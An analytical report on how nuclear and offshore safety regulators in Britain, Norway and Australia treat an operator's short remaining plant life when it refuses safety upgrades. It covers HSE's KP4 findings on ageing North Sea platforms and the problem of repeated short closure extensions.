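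SHP also attributes to Lord Oaksey, in *Coltness*, the view that the answer depends on whether the "time, trouble and expense" of the precautions are disproportionate. ICLR lists Oaksey as one of the judges in *Marshall*, so the words probably come from that case. Oaksey meant the time it takes to provide a precaution, which is part of the sacrifice, whereas Lord Atkin's few minutes were how long people were exposed, which affects the size of the risk. An operator that argues from a short remaining life is using "time" in Atkin's sense, so the phrase "money, time or trouble" in *Edwards* gives it no direct support. When ONR discusses why it may not be reasonably practicable to modernise an old facility, it refers inspectors to a separate guide, *So Far As Is Reasonably Practicable*, for the case law on "time".

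*Coltness* is weak authority for leaving out an upgrade for years. The exposure in that case was the only way to repair the machine, whereas an operator can usually run a plant with better protection, or stop running it. The exposure endangered almost nobody but the engineer, while an accident in the last years of a nuclear plant could harm the whole workforce and the people living nearby. Ten minutes is also less than a millionth of a 25-year operating life, but the last five years are a fifth of it. The case does support the principle that less exposure means less risk to weigh against the cost. The calculation already reflects this by counting the years of protection, so the case does not justify a further allowance for being close to the end.

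### HSE's approach

HSE appears to have no equivalent of ONR's ten-year figure. Its withdrawn circular for major-hazard sites made allowances for existing plants but set no maximum remaining life and did not require an irrevocable closing date. Remaining life would affect the decision only through the calculation.

The plant in the table with 12 years left could therefore have a better case before HSE than before ONR. HSE's approach avoids a sudden change at ten years, since each extra year adds to the benefit of the measure. But the inspector has to question the closing date without a rule to cite. An operator that announces closure in three years, with no legal obligation to close then, can use three years in the calculation unless somebody objects.

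HSE treats a postponed closure as a change in circumstances that requires the operator to reconsider its refusal. But by then, people may already have spent years without the protection, and the operator can argue again from the new closing date.

### Is a strict rule worth the money?

Operators can fairly object that a strict rule makes them spend money where it does little good. If a company owns two identical plants, one with three years left and one with 25, the same equipment provides about eight times the benefit at the second, so the company would protect more people by spending the money there.

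The demand for an irrevocable date can also penalise an operator who admits that the date is uncertain. Suppose a plant has a 90% chance of closing in three years and a 10% chance of running for 13. Its expected remaining life is four years, just under the measure's break-even life of 4.2 years, so the calculation supports not fitting the measure. But under ONR's condition, the operator cannot rely on the closing date at all, because it might move.

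ONR also expects operators to consider whether a measure could create dangers beyond those of installing it, for example if a safety system activates when it should not.

Complaints of wasted effort have official backing. NEI Magazine reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce blamed rigid application of good practice for "excessive nugatory effort" across the nuclear industry. Ministers promised "effective and proportionate regulation" in the UK Government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles for applying ALARP to nuclear sites. Such complaints are strongest where the new equipment will soon be scrapped.

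The regulator's best reply is that the company controls the closing date. A company that is certain to close its plant in three years loses little by giving up the power to postpone. If it refuses, it probably values the option of staying open, and the inspector has reason to doubt that the plant will close in three years. The 10% chance of a longer life in the example is also the company's own estimate, and the company saves £20,000 if that estimate is low enough.

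ONR can also argue that old plants may need improvement most, because their safety margins may have shrunk. Under the rule, the operator can still show that a measure is grossly disproportionate because the building has no room for it or because installing it would expose workers to too much radiation. The operator can also offer a cheaper partial measure instead.

This is a good argument for requiring a binding date, but a much weaker one for the ten-year limit. If a plant must by law close in 12 years, its closing date is as certain as if it had to close in nine, and the calculation already counts the three extra years of benefit. Inspectors would have little reason to reject its case just because it has more than ten years left. Some operators may also sincerely intend to close but have no legal way to commit themselves, and they could meet the requirement for a binding date only if ONR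 or the government gave them a way to do so.

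## What did HSE find when it inspected ageing North Sea platforms?

HSE has no ten-year rule for remaining life, so its control over arguments based on it depends on what its inspectors check. Many North Sea platforms have kept producing for longer than their designers intended, and from 2010 to 2013 HSE inspected how operators were managing ageing platforms in Key Programme 4 (KP4). It found that senior managers took ageing seriously, but that operators often started life-extension studies late and made little use of their own records to predict when equipment would fail. HSE's summaries of KP4 and the press coverage do not mention any upgrade that an operator refused because its platform would soon close.

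### What HSE means by ageing

HSE defines ageing plant as plant that is, or may be, no longer fully fit for purpose because it has deteriorated or become obsolete (Berry, *Ageing plant*, HSE slides from about 2013). The definition depends on the equipment's condition and how that is changing, not on how many years it has been running.

Equipment can age very quickly. Berry describes a leak of highly toxic gas at an onshore plant, from a manifold that was less than 18 months old. The operator knew the gas wore these pipes out and planned to replace them after about 18 months. But the process had been unstable, and unusually many cold starts had left droplets of liquid in the gas, which eroded parts of the metal much faster than normal. Contractors measured the walls and reported that some areas were at or below the minimum thickness. The site engineer had a backlog of work, and nobody decided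 to stop production before a pinhole opened.

Equipment can also become obsolete without wearing out. *Managing Fire and Explosion Hazards on Offshore Ageing Installations* (Holmes, Connolly and colleagues, 2009), a paper by HSE and its laboratory, includes improvements in knowledge and good practice among the ageing issues an operator has to consider. For example, designers of the earliest North Sea platforms chose fire-resistant coatings meant for burning materials like wood and paper, not oil and gas. Engineers have also learned that explosions can produce higher pressures than the designers of many platforms expected.

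The difference between repairs and upgrades matters because a short remaining life can justify skipping an upgrade but not a repair. A worn-out fire pump needs repair, but a coating that was never suitable for an oil fire needs an upgrade, even if it is in perfect condition.

The hazard can also change. When a reservoir empties, its pressure falls and the operator may need to add compressors. The wells may also produce more gas, or more hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous and speeds up corrosion. Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, points out in its guidance for operators, *Ageing assets and life extension* (2026), that a fire protection system designed for oil may then be inadequate.

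NOPSEMA accepts HSE's finding that a platform's age is not a reliable measure of its condition, but regards age as a reasonable general indicator that ageing problems are becoming more likely. A regulator could therefore use age to decide which platforms to visit first, but would need measurements to judge what each one needs.

According to Berry, HSE's onshore programme linked about 60% of major accidents to the technical integrity of the plant, and ageing contributed to half of those, or about 30% of all major accidents. In the European Union's accident database, ageing accounted for about 28% of reported major losses of containment (escapes of dangerous substances).

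### How operators extend a platform's life in Britain

Before an installation starts operating, the regulator must accept its safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the installation is safe enough to operate. The current rules are the Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015. HSE explains how an operator can comply with them in *Integrity Management of FPSOs/FSUs* (2025), an information sheet on floating vessels that process or store oil at sea. The operator must update the safety case when the structure, equipment or processes change. If a change is "material", the regulator must formally assess and accept it.

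When an installation reaches the end of its original design life, HSE wants the operator to carry out a formal life-extension assessment. The operator has to re-evaluate all the major accident risks and show that the installation's integrity is as high as is reasonably practicable. Depending on the result, the operator may then have to submit a material change to the safety case. This implies that an extension does not always need HSE's acceptance. Operators that have to change the structure or how they run the installation presumably need acceptance more often than those that don't.

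The assessment is due at the end of the design life, whatever closing date the operator has announced. Suppose a company builds a platform to last 40 years, announces in year 20 that the platform will close in year 25, and refuses an upgrade because only five years are left. If the platform then keeps producing until year 35, the reason for refusing the upgrade no longer holds, but the assessment never falls due because the platform closes before the end of its design life.

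The main check in such a situation is the thorough review, in which the operator re-examines the whole safety case at least every five years. Holmes and colleagues describe what HSE expects from the review, based on Offshore Information Sheet 4/2009. HSE issued the sheet when the previous regulations, from 2005, were in force, and still lists it on *Offshore oil and gas*, its resource page for the industry.

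In a thorough review, the operator has to compare its safety case with current standards, HSE guidance and industry practice "for new installations". It then evaluates any shortcomings, and identifies and makes reasonably practicable improvements. Suppose the platform with water sprays over only half its equipment is reviewed in year 30, and the operator has to consider fitting the rest. If the owner still expects to close it in year 33, the extra sprays would protect people for at most three years. If the owner now plans to produce until year 38, the operator has to count up to eight years of protection, though it could still argue that the sprays cost too much.

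The operator also has to confirm that the safety case is likely to remain adequate until the next review, and identify anything that may limit the life of the installation or its safety equipment. These statements could help an inspector check the closing date an operator gives. An operator that describes its structure as sound for another 15 years, but counts only three years of benefit when it argues against an upgrade, should have to explain the difference.

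The operator sends HSE only a summary of the review. On ageing, the summary should briefly describe the issues considered, any life-extension assessment or revised risk assessment, changes in management, and the effect on the case for safety. Holmes and colleagues do not include rejected improvements among these details, so an inspector may have to ask whether the operator has refused an upgrade because of a short remaining life.

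### What led to Key Programme 4

HSE had already found widespread neglect offshore in Key Programme 3 (KP3), when its inspectors visited nearly 100 installations, about 40% of the total, between 2004 and 2007. They tested equipment such as fire pumps, gas detectors and emergency shutdown valves, and examined how operators maintained it. The general condition of the plant was poor on more than half of the installations. Operators often did not fully understand the state of their plant, or how the decay of ordinary equipment could stop safety equipment from working.

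Holmes and colleagues report a concern that some operators were not dealing effectively with deterioration that followed several years of underinvestment while oil prices were low. Financial pressure of this kind does not count in the ALARP test.

KP3 mainly checked whether equipment worked at the time. It did not establish whether operators were prepared to run platforms for years beyond their design life, so HSE piloted a new set of inspections with three operators. According to Berry, the pilot covered general management, structural integrity, fire and explosion, corrosion, and mechanical systems. Inspectors used standard questions for each topic.

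In the pilot, operators did not explicitly consider ageing when they extended a platform's life, and their approaches varied between companies and between topics. Maintenance was not always a high priority, commercial pressures influenced how companies managed their equipment, and they relied on contractors and outside experts. The pilot covered only three companies, too few to represent the whole industry, but HSE concluded that it needed a full programme.

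### How HSE carried out the programme

HSE launched KP4 in July 2010. SHP reported in *HSE's offshore inspection programme to target ageing structures* (2010) that the programme's aims included finding out how each company managed the risks of ageing and life extension. According to Berry, HSE also wanted to raise awareness, enforce improvements where it found shortcomings, and develop a common approach across the industry.

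Chambers and Harte (2015) explain in *Data Trending to Support Ageing and Life Extension (ALE)* that specialist inspectors visited companies onshore and offshore, using templates for each subject. In a separate study of how companies used their data, HSE's laboratory questioned the inspectors, oil and gas engineers, and specialist contractors.

HSE published an interim report on 6 November 2012. By then it had carried out onshore and offshore checks at 65% of the companies responsible for installations, according to Energy Voice's *HSE welcomes drive towards better safety*. It launched the final report in 2014 at an industry seminar in Aberdeen. OE Digital's *Life extension guidance issued* records that the industry published three guidance documents at the same time, which company specialists and HSE inspectors had written together.

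Accounts differ on how many installations HSE examined. Energy Voice reported that HSE assessed 33 installations over three years. The lawyers Cooper and Brooker, writing in *Offshore*, refer to "33 onshore and offshore inspections". If HSE counted onshore and offshore visits separately, those 33 inspections might cover only about half as many installations.

Either figure is a small share of the installations in British waters. If 100 installations were about 40% of the total during KP3, there were about 250, and 33 would be about 13% of them. HSE also targeted its inspections, so its findings can show that a problem existed but not what proportion of platforms had it. But HSE covered a much larger share of companies than of platforms. A company usually applies the same management system across its platforms, so the findings about management are probably more representative than those about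 the condition of particular equipment.

The most quoted figure from the period is that half of Britain's fixed platforms had reached or passed their design life. Energy Voice attributed it to HSE, and Berry gave the same proportion for fixed platforms that had exceeded their design life. A second Energy Voice article applied the figure to the 33 installations in the programme instead, which may be a mistake. Cooper and Brooker wrote that about half of the fixed platforms were approaching or past their "anticipated field life". This differs from design life because a reservoir can run out before or after the platform reaches the age it was designed for. Berry added that about a quarter of offshore pipelines had passed their design life, and that the share could exceed half within ten years.

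### What the inspectors found

HSE concluded that the old platforms could continue to produce safely if operators maintained them properly. Many companies had adopted good practice, and taking part in KP4 prompted some to do further work. Berry reported that many companies had commissioned or carried out independent reviews of how they managed their equipment. Some had held events on ageing for offshore workers, although HSE wanted companies to involve their workers more, according to SHP's *Offshore industry must do more on workforce involvement, says HSE*.

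The main weakness was that companies applied what they knew inconsistently. For example, Energy Voice reported that studies to identify the work needed for a life extension had started late. A late start delays any retrofit found necessary, because the equipment still has to be ordered and fitted. If an operator finds in the last year of the design life that it needs a new fire system that takes three years to install, people will work on the platform without it for at least two years of the extension.

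HSE's other major criticism concerned data trending, which means tracking measurements over time to estimate when equipment will fail. HSE's *Benefits of data management and data trending* lists two key findings from KP4: companies could make better use of trending, and they had not identified leading indicators suitable for decisions about life extension. Leading indicators warn of future problems, but most companies measured only the present state of their equipment.

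Chambers and Harte found that companies did almost no trend analysis to support life-extension decisions, and that their record-keeping made it difficult. Maintenance systems often recorded only whether equipment had passed or failed a test. A pump that had barely passed therefore looked the same as one in excellent condition, and the record could not help an engineer decide whether to repair or replace it. Contractors who measured pipe thickness often kept the raw measurements themselves. When a company replaced a pump, it might reuse the old pump's label, so the new pump appeared to have a long history of failures.

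Records also disappeared when large oil companies sold platforms to smaller ones, and the new owner sometimes had to rebuild its knowledge of the equipment from scratch. Chambers and Harte call this evidence anecdotal, and their other findings come from discussions rather than a count of companies. But the pattern is plausible, and it affects old platforms most because they have accumulated the most records.

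A simulated example from the same paper shows how a company can misjudge a vessel's remaining life even when it tracks its data. The vessel's wall must stay at least 3 millimetres thick. From 2004 to early 2008 it thins steadily, and at that rate it would reach the minimum in about 2018. Then corrosion speeds up, and the wall reaches 3 millimetres by January 2011, about seven years early. Chambers and Harte warn that engineers might notice such a change too late, and recommend more sophisticated statistics for problems like corrosion.

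These failings weaken any calculation based on a short remaining life, because an operator that does not know how quickly its equipment is deteriorating may underestimate a retrofit's yearly benefit, even if it has the number of years right.

HSE also criticised companies for having too few plans to deal with creeping change, in which small alterations add up to a serious risk. Berry gives an example from an onshore plant, where old ducts carrying flammable gas had developed holes. The gas was normally at slightly higher pressure than the air outside, which kept the air out. The operator had earlier replaced a valve whose stops kept it from closing fully with one that had no stops. When process problems arose, the fan pulled the pressure below that of the outside air, air entered through the holes, and the gas exploded. The ducts were no longer part of routine inspections, and the operator's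 hazard analysis had not treated such an explosion as credible, so nobody had identified either the ducts or the missing valve stops as critical to safety.

Cooper and Brooker, who had worked on the prosecution after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil terminal, noticed that HSE's criticisms of offshore companies closely matched the causes of that accident. A fuel gauge at Buncefield kept sticking, and a safety switch failed to stop a tank from overflowing. The underlying problem was that the companies had not tracked how these devices were performing and had accepted repairing them only after they failed. The resemblance shows that weak records and slow changes can contribute to a disaster, but not that any North Sea platform was close to one.

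Based on these findings, HSE recommended that companies manage obsolete equipment better, develop indicators that warn of future loss of integrity, periodically audit how they manage ageing, and improve their data. Susan Mackenzie, the HSE director responsible for hazardous installations, also said companies should treat ageing as a distinct activity within their plans for managing equipment.

The industry accepted the report. The trade association Oil & Gas UK (OGUK) had already begun work with HSE in 2011 that led to OGUK's *Guidelines on the Management of Ageing and Life Extension*, first issued in April 2012. OGUK's policy manager, Bob Lauder, had said in response to the interim report that mature platforms were not necessarily less safe, "they're just older", according to Offshore's *HSE acknowledges UK asset integrity progress*. HSE largely agreed about the condition of equipment. But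 good maintenance preserves a platform's existing protection without bringing an old fire system up to the standard of a new one.

### Did operators refuse upgrades because closure was near?

KP4 provides little evidence about decisions to retrofit safety measures. HSE's *Report on Key Programme 4 (KP4)* describes the programme as an investigation of how ageing and life extension affect the risk of major accidents. The findings that HSE staff and the press reported are about maintenance, planning and data. An operator could have done well on all three by keeping its original fire pumps in good order, without fitting the extra sprays that a new platform would have.

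Berry, Chambers and Harte, Cooper and Brooker, and Energy Voice do not describe inspectors checking whether platforms closed on the dates their owners had announced, or recalculating an operator's case for leaving out an improvement. Their accounts therefore cannot show how often operators relied on a short remaining life.

There are some reasons to suspect that companies deliberately put off upgrades to save money before closure. The pilot found that commercial pressure influenced how companies managed equipment, and Chambers and Harte report that dwindling reserves had led companies to concentrate on short-term problems. A company in that position has a motive to delay an upgrade. But late studies and poor records can also result from bad planning.

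To find out, HSE would need to collect from each operator the improvements it rejected, the closing date it assumed at the time, and the closing date it expects now. The thorough reviews should already contain much of this, because operators must assess how far their platforms fall short of new ones. HSE could begin with platforms that have passed an announced closing date and ask which improvements their operators rejected before that date.

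It is also unclear how firmly HSE enforced improvements under KP4. For a parallel programme at onshore chemical sites, Berry reports 25 improvement notices, which require a company to correct a breach of the law, and two prohibition notices, which stop a dangerous activity. These were issued for ageing plant in 2011/12, after inspectors had examined the subject at 192 sites. The accounts of KP4 give no comparable count of notices.

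### What has HSE found since?

HSE returned to the subject in its 2025 information sheet on floating installations, some of which have passed their design life. The sheet is based on recent inspections by HSE and OPRED, the government's offshore environmental regulator. Inspectors found hulls that had corroded more than the designers had allowed for. Some operators had not updated their vessels' loading limits to reflect the vessels' current condition. Others had repaired fire and blast walls with materials or methods that could not withstand a fire or blast.

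Several of the problems resemble those from KP4. Companies had lost knowledge of particular vessels through staff turnover or changes of ownership, and could not get spare parts for obsolete control systems. They had also repeatedly deferred maintenance of safety equipment, creating backlogs that HSE described as "insurmountable". These backlogs weaken the case for tolerating risk when little operating life remains, since the calculation assumes that the existing safety equipment works.

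HSE also found operators failing to comply with their own safety cases, "particularly in late life". An operator that does not comply with its safety case cannot rely on it to show how much risk remains without an upgrade. Independent verifiers, whose job is to check safety equipment, often confirmed only that the operator had carried out its own checks, not that the equipment was in good condition.

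The sheet shows that some of the problems HSE identified a decade earlier were still occurring. Readers cannot tell from it whether the industry as a whole has improved or got worse, because HSE does not say how many vessels had each failing, and because floating installations have problems that fixed platforms do not, such as worn moorings.

HSE's advice suggests that safety work may become more expensive as an installation approaches closure. Late in the installation's life, the operator may need a longer shutdown to complete its inspections, or a "walk to work" vessel, which brings extra workers alongside. HSE recommends that designers allow from the start for the beds and lifeboat places these workers will need. It also recommends a yearly summary of each installation's condition, listing overdue inspections, unresolved defects and the main threats to its integrity. This would give an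 inspector more recent evidence than a five-yearly review.

The finding that half of fixed platforms had reached their design life is more than ten years old. It is a poor guide to the situation in 2026 because some platforms have since closed and others have passed their design life. NOPSEMA wrote in March 2026 that Australia's offshore facilities ranged in age from four years to more than 50, similar to those in the North Sea.

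### How do Norway and Australia handle life extension?

Norway has required operators to submit an "application for consent to life extension", described in *Requirements for life extension of ageing offshore production installations*, a 2008 report for Havtil, the country's offshore safety regulator. The application gives the operator and the regulator a fixed point at which to assess how ageing has affected the installation and plan for the additional years. The report concludes that operators can extend the life of fixed installations if they properly manage the integrity of the structure and equipment.

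Many Norwegian facilities were also approaching or past their design life while their fields still held oil and gas that might be profitable to extract, according to *Ageing and life extension for offshore facilities in general* (2010), a study by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. SINTEF warned that the condition of the facilities' structures and systems might not be acceptable for extended operation.

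A consent requirement has an advantage over a review held every five years whatever the operator is planning. The operator has to make its case when it wants more time, so the regulator can ask about safety upgrades the operator refused earlier while it can still say no. In principle, the regulator could consent only if the operator fits an upgrade that it previously rejected because closure was near. But if consent is needed only at the end of the design life, an operator can postpone an earlier closing date without this check, as it can in Britain.

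Operators in Australia must revise their safety cases every five years, and in certain other circumstances, and explain how they will keep their safety equipment effective. NOPSEMA expects each revision to reflect the facility's age and outlook and the events of the previous five years. Over the last decade, its inspectors have found the same problems that HSE found in the North Sea.

| Country | Main check on life extension | What the regulator decides |
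|---|---|---|
| Britain | Assessment at the end of the design life, and a thorough review at least every five years | Whether to accept the extension, if it involves a material change to the safety case |
| Norway, as described in 2008 | Application to extend the installation's life | Whether to consent to the extension |
| Australia | Revision of the safety case every five years, and in certain other circumstances | Whether to accept the revised safety case |

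NOPSEMA's guidance, which updates its June 2021 edition, deals most directly with changes to a facility's closing date. Under the guidance, an operator should begin planning before a facility passes its original design life "or beyond an already specified asset life extension period". It should also consider how the extension affects safety as part of the business decision to change the closing date. An operator following this advice would have to reassess the facility's condition, future risks and required work before committing to more years of production.

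NOPSEMA also wants companies to tell a facility's maintenance staff when they intend to close it, and expects companies of any size or financial position to keep equipment safe at every stage of its life. Buyers should expect an old platform to cost more to maintain than a new one. The guidance introduces no new legal requirements. An Australian operator that changes its closing date without reconsidering an upgrade has not followed the guidance, but NOPSEMA may not find out until the operator next revises its safety case, up to five years later.

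## Can repeated short extensions put off an upgrade for ever?

An operator that postpones closure through a series of short extensions may reconsider a rejected upgrade each time and reject it again, even if it does every calculation correctly.

Suppose a chemical plant is due to close, but its owner decides to run it for three more years. A new fire-protection system would cost £1 million and prevent £30,000 of expected harm a year. With a disproportion factor of 5, the system would need to operate for 6.7 years to justify its cost (£1 million ÷ £150,000). Three years of protection justify spending only £450,000, so the owner decides not to install it.

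Three years later the owner extends the plant's life by another three. The system still costs £1 million and the ceiling is still £450,000, so the operator refuses again. After four extensions, the plant has run for 12 years without the system, with £360,000 in expected harm. If the owner had announced a single 12-year extension at the start, the ceiling would have been £1.8 million and the operator would have had to fit the system.

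The same thing could happen at a fifth extension, or a tenth. As long as the cost and the annual benefit stay the same, any extension shorter than 6.7 years is too short to justify fitting the system. An operator that can choose the length of its extensions can therefore choose whether it has to fit it.

Regulators have warned against similar ways of dividing up a problem. ONR expects operators to assess the risk of a multi-year project over its whole duration. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells its analysts to avoid "piecemeal evaluation" of related safety issues. That guidance concerns separate hazards rather than separate periods, but splitting 12 years into four periods has much the same effect.

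Repeated extensions can also defeat a policy of waiting for old plant to wear out. In its withdrawn circular on major-hazard sites, HSE chose not to enforce improvements where the only concern was that one accident could kill many people, but no individual faced a high risk. It asked operators to make cheap improvements voluntarily, and suggested that larger ones might come when safer alternatives replaced plant at the end of its useful life. If the owner keeps extending the plant's life, those larger improvements may never happen.

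### Where the calculation goes wrong

It is a mistake to treat the three years the owner has announced as the plant's remaining life, because the owner may well extend it again.

Let *p* be the probability that each three-year period leads to another. The plant will certainly run for the first three years. It will run for the next three with probability *p*, for the three after that with probability *p*², and so on. Adding these up gives

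*expected remaining life = 3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − p)*

| Chance of another extension | Expected remaining life | Ceiling on spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 years | £450,000 |
| 25% | 4 years | £600,000 |
| 50% | 6 years | £900,000 |
| 55% | 6.7 years | £1 million |
| 75% | 12 years | £1.8 million |
| 90% | 30 years | £4.5 million |

If the chance of another extension is above 55%, the operator has to fit the system now, even though the announced closing date is only three years away.

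The formula assumes the extensions could continue indefinitely. If the plant physically cannot last more than 12 years, the threshold rises from 55% to about 61%, or to about 71% if the limit is nine years. If the plant can last only six more years, the operator may refuse however likely an extension is, because six years is less than the break-even life.

Official methods already allow this kind of weighting. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered requiring better vents to relieve pressure in the containment buildings of some older reactors. In the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements*, staff weighted each cost and benefit by its probability and accounted for the year in which it would occur. An analyst could similarly weight each year's costs and benefits by the probability that the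 plant will still be running.

A stated lifetime can be too short for a retrofit judgment even if nobody meant to mislead. According to a review of ONR's guidance on plant operating beyond its design life, engineers often set the original limits because they know too little to predict how materials will behave over long periods. A low figure is cautious for judging whether old steel will hold, but incautious for judging a retrofit, because it can understate how many years of protection a new safety system would provide.

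Estimating *p* is difficult, but an inspector would have some evidence. INRAG (2021), an international group of nuclear risk experts, says that British reactor licences have no time limit and that operators are likely to run their reactors for as long as possible. That suggests *p* is high for reactors, but it isn't evidence about a chemical plant with a failing market. The operator's own preparations are more specific evidence because, according to the review for ONR, work to justify running equipment beyond its design life has to begin before that life ends. An operator that has already commissioned such studies probably thinks an extension is a real possibility.

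### Can the operator wait and see?

An operator might accept that the plant could run for longer but prefer to wait until it knows whether the plant will. If the operator buys the system now and the plant closes in three years, it will have spent £1 million to prevent £90,000 of harm. Waiting lets the operator avoid that outcome, and so has what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open.

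Whether waiting makes sense depends on what the operator will learn. Suppose a supply contract comes up for renewal in three years, and the customer is as likely to renew as not. If the customer renews, the plant will run for another 15 years after that. If not, it will close. The expected remaining life is 10.5 years, so the ordinary calculation supports fitting the system now. But if the operator waits, there is an even chance it will never have to buy the system, which saves £500,000 on average. Waiting also leaves the plant without protection for three years, with £90,000 of expected harm. The saving is 5.6 times the harm, just above the disproportion factor of 5, so there is an argument for waiting.

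HSE would probably have rejected that argument. Its withdrawn circular on ALARP decisions required operators to compare every option with the same baseline, and barred them from choosing a less protective option because it was much cheaper. Compared with doing nothing, fitting the system now costs 3.2 times its benefit, well below the factor of 5.

Even if a regulator accepted the argument, it would not justify repeated refusals. It works only if the operator fits the system once the customer renews. It also depends on the operator learning something decisive. If the chance of another extension is the same every time, the operator will be in the same position in three years as it is now, and comparing the saving with the lost protection will give the same 55% threshold.

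### "We did not expect to continue"

An operator challenged about repeated refusals to upgrade might reply that each time it sincerely expected to close. This is a good defence of the first refusal, because under *Edwards* the operator judges the risk in advance.

Each extension weakens the defence, because it is evidence that another will follow. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 90% chance that the owner is leaving the business and a 10% chance that it means to stay. The chance of each further extension is 20% if the owner is leaving and 80% if it is staying. The expected remaining life is 3.75 years in the first case and 15 years in the second, which gives a weighted average of 4.9 years. That is below the break-even life, so the operator may refuse the upgrade.

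If the owner then extends again, the inspector should revise these beliefs. An owner that means to stay is four times as likely to extend as one that is leaving, so the probability that this owner means to stay rises from 10% to 31%. The expected remaining life rises to 7.2 years, so in this example the defence works only once and the operator then has to fit the system.

The inspector has to average the lifetimes, not the probabilities of another extension. After the extension, the average probability of another is 38%. Putting that into the formula gives only 4.9 years, which would wrongly support a second refusal. This estimate is too low because the few owners who mean to stay account for a large share of the years of operation.

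A run of extensions does not prove that the owner was dishonest. If 125 owners each had a true 20% chance of extending each time, on average one of them would extend three times in a row. An inspector who looks only at plants that are still running will meet that owner and none of the many who closed on time. But the inspector can insist on a better forecast without proving dishonesty.

### "Past exposure cannot be undone"

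By the fourth extension, people have gone nine years without the system. The operator can argue that the decision should depend only on the years ahead, because fitting the system now cannot reduce the risk people have already faced.

This is correct, because the system would still prevent only £90,000 of harm if the plant really will close in three years. Adding the harm it would have prevented since the first extension would count protection that nobody can now receive.

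However, the reply does not show that the plant will run for only three more years. Although the earlier extensions cannot count as a benefit, they are evidence of how long the plant will run. They may also cast doubt on the earlier refusals, if the operator had good reason at the time to expect a longer life. ONR's draft safety assessment principles are consistent with this use of past extensions, since they say that the safety case for each stage of a plant's life should take account of previous and future stages.

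### "The money could protect more people elsewhere"

An operator that also owns a newer plant could prevent more harm by spending the £1 million there.

But if the newer plant has 25 years left, its ceiling is £3.75 million, so the operator must fit the system there anyway. It cannot use one measure the law already requires as a reason for not taking another. It also cannot rely on what the money might achieve at another company, because ONR does not count risks and costs outside the operator's own undertaking. The reply also assumes that the company would spend the money on safety, but the money might go to shareholders.

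The reply is stronger when people or equipment, rather than money, are in short supply. If only one team of specialists can install the system, the team should probably start at the newer plant. ONR's allowance for difficulties in prioritising work might then justify a delay at the older plant, but the delay should end when the team becomes available.

A more fundamental version of this objection is about the disproportion factor. Without the factor, the system would have to run for 33 years to repay its cost, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test even for a 12-year extension. Someone who thinks gross disproportion is too strict a test could reasonably see little harm in the repeated refusals. That is an argument for changing the factor for every plant, but it does not justify exempting a plant from the requirement because it got its 12 years in four extensions instead of one.

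### "The upgrade will become necessary eventually"

Finally, the operator might argue that the upgrade won't be put off for ever, because as the plant deteriorates the system will prevent more harm each year, until even a three-year extension is enough to justify installing it.

Ageing and new knowledge can raise the estimated benefit of an upgrade. BMK's *Safety Implications of Lifetime Extensions*, a paper from Austria's climate ministry, gives the examples of reactor materials weakened by radiation and of earthquake or flood risks that designers underestimated.

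The correction may come very late, though. If the annual benefit starts at £30,000 and grows by 5% a year, the operator can refuse the upgrade at every extension until year 18. With 10% growth it can refuse until year 9, and with 20% until year 6. A falling price has a similar effect. The system has to cost £450,000 or less before a three-year extension justifies it. The price reaches that level in time for the extension in year 18 if it falls by 5% a year, and in time for the one in year 9 if it falls by 10%.

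The reply therefore holds only if the plant is deteriorating quickly or the technology is rapidly becoming cheaper. The technology can also become more expensive, for example if the manufacturer stops making parts that fit an old plant. At a nuclear site, the risk might grow to the level ONR treats as unacceptable before the calculation supports the upgrade. The operator would then have to act regardless of the remaining life, but people would have faced a rising risk until then.

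### What each remedy would cost

The table shows several ways a regulator could respond to the same plant, both if it closes after three years, as announced, and if it runs for 12. It assumes that the operator can fit the system immediately and that discounting makes no difference.

| Remedy | Decision at the first extension | If the plant closes after 3 years | If the plant runs for 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
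| None: use the announced date | Refuse | Spends nothing, prevents nothing | Spends nothing, prevents nothing |
| Use expected life, with a 60% chance of each further extension | Fit | Spends £1 million to prevent £90,000 of harm | Spends £1 million to prevent £360,000 of harm |
| Assume at least 10 years | Fit | Spends £1 million to prevent £90,000 of harm | Spends £1 million to prevent £360,000 of harm |
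| Require a binding closing date | Refuse, if the operator accepts the date | Spends nothing, prevents nothing | Cannot happen |
| Reopen the refusal at each extension, using announced dates | Refuse | Spends nothing, prevents nothing | Spends nothing, prevents nothing |
| Reopen the refusal at each extension, using the inspector's revised forecast | Refuse, then fit in year 3 | Spends nothing, prevents nothing | Spends £1 million to prevent £270,000 of harm |
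| Require an interim measure costing £150,000 that removes 40% of the risk | Fit the interim measure | Spends £150,000 to prevent £36,000 of harm | Spends £150,000 to prevent £144,000 of harm |

**Using expected life** corrects the mistake, but some operators will buy systems they turn out not to need. If 100 plants each have a 60% chance of every further extension, about 40 will close after three years, and their operators will have spent £40 million to prevent £3.6 million of harm. Across all 100 plants, the cost is £100 million and the harm prevented is £22.5 million. The cost is 4.4 times the harm prevented, so the policy as a whole passes the test at a factor of 5. The main difficulty is still that the forecast comes from the operator.

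**Assuming a minimum horizon** avoids the argument about probabilities. Ten years would be a natural choice for a nuclear site because, as the review for ONR explains, periodic safety reviews look at least ten years ahead and normally to the end of the plant's life. The rule is easy to check and hard to manipulate. But it treats a plant certain to close in three years like one that will probably run for ten, so it wastes the most money at plants whose operators are most honest about closing. Exempting plants with a binding closure date would remove much of that waste.

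**Requiring a binding closing date** costs the operator almost nothing if the plant closes on time. If circumstances change, the cost could be much higher, because a useful plant would have to close even if its owner were now willing to pay for the upgrade. A binding date also doesn't protect anyone during the three remaining years, and the regulator still needs one of the other remedies for operators that refuse to commit to a date.

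**Reopening refused measures** has the clearest basis in existing guidance. HSE's withdrawn circular describes a continuing duty to keep possible improvements under review. According to the review for ONR, which summarises an earlier edition of ONR's ALARP guide, a change in a facility's lifetime may affect its existing ALARP arguments, which the operator must then identify and review. The current edition states more generally that the duty is ongoing and that changes in circumstances can alter the risk.

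Reopening the upgrade decision adds no burden if the plant closes on time, because only an extension triggers it. But reopening does not help if the operator repeats the calculation with a new three-year date. It would catch an owner who extends once by seven years but miss one who extends four times by three years each. To stop repeated refusals, the operator also has to make a new forecast of the remaining life that accounts for its previous extensions.

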